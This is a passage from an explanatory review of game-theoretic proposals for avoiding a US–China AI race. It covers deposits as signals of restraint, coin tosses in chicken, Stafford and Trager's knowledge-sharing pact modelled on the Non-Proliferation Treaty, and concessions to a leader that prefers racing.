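| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Immediately, with a refund for restraint | If the deposit is large enough |

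Sunk and installment costs don't show that a state will keep its promise, because they are the same whether or not it does. An aggressive state may even be more willing than a non-aggressive one to bear them, since avoiding an attack gives it the chance to dominate later.

A deposit could be some of the country's AI chips. The United States could house them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Such a deposit could also guarantee the penalties in a treaty. But powerful AI could create so much wealth that the deposit would be too small to matter by the time it was needed, which the paper calls the power shift problem. A dominant state might also take the deposit back. There is also a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions change with its leaders or with the experience of having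 so much power.

A stronger approach is to make aggression impossible, which could involve training AI systems to refuse to help with it or building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that no unrestricted systems existed elsewhere. More modest steps include giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force and appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words. An American promise of restraint would therefore be less convincing while the United States was racing hard.

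*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about rivals that are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 in a war to prevent that. If China were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would attack unless it put the chance of American aggression below 20 percent. But if it saw only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it was possible, it would hold off as long as it put the chance of aggression below 80 percent. Imperfect signals of American restraint could be enough in the second case, though probably not in the first.

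### Deciding who holds back

In a game of chicken, an agreement has to settle which state gives way. In the earlier example, racing alone was worth 7, mutual restraint 6, lone restraint 3 and mutual racing 2. The two states could toss a coin in public and let the winner race. Each would get 5 on average, compared with 4.5 in the equilibrium where both choose at random. Neither would gain by ignoring the result, because the loser would get 2 instead of 3 if it raced, and the winner would get 6 instead of 7 if it held back.

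An existing lead could serve the same purpose as a coin toss, which no government would accept, if the leader compensated the laggard. The two states would still argue over the amount. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, first identified by the economist Thomas Schelling, between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best terms. In chicken, a state can try to improve its terms by publicly committing itself to race. Negotiators therefore need to start before either side has made a commitment it can't withdraw, and to agree that neither will make one during the talks.

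Stafford and Trager analyse one form of compensation in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). In their model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits, sometimes causes accidents that harm both, and may at any point lead to a transformative AI that ends the race. Under the pact they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. If either breaks the pact, the race resumes.

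The pact can fail if the gap between the leader and the laggard is too small or too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. When the leader is three or more ahead, it is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. Higher stakes can help, because they give the leader more reason to share so that the laggard won't compete. The example assumes that the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning. If the harm and benefit are equal, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

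Sharing knowledge can also sustain a pact where cash payments would not. If the leader paid cash and kept its discoveries to itself, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before it fell too far behind, and a leader that foresaw that would not pay in the first place. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the pact. The same reasoning counts against promises to share the prize after the race.

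Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. Secret research is then not worthwhile for the laggard. In a separate version of the model, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. They don't test a version in which neither side can see the other's research.

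Their historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only banned them from acquiring any, and the final text also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The treaty may not be the only reason, since many countries also relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to do so.

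The United States currently does the opposite with China, using export controls to keep technology from reaching it. China may also be too close behind to accept such a pact. It would have to let the United States reach the most powerful technology first, whereas most countries that signed the nuclear treaty were forgoing a weapon that others already had. China would probably want a guarantee against domination as well as a supply of older discoveries, and *Demonstrating Restraint* shows how hard that guarantee would be to give.

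### When one side prefers the race

Trust and inspection cannot produce an agreement between two states if one of them doesn't want it. Perry World House points out that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

Sometimes better terms, such as a slowdown that lets the leader keep part of its lead, are enough to get the leader to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could also offer concessions. In their figures, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at 1.08 and an equal agreement at 1. The laggard values the race at 0.27, so it could make up the leader's loss of 0.08 and still be much better off than if it raced.

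If both governments think that faster AI development is worth the danger, there are no such terms, and an agreement has to wait until at least one of them changes its mind and the other can be persuaded. An accident that raised estimates of the risk might bring this about, as might a change of government. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network, that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

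Work on the technology for checking an agreement needs to start before both governments want a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that chips with built-in guarantees could take several years to develop. If work on them starts later, AGI could arrive before either government can check what the other is doing.
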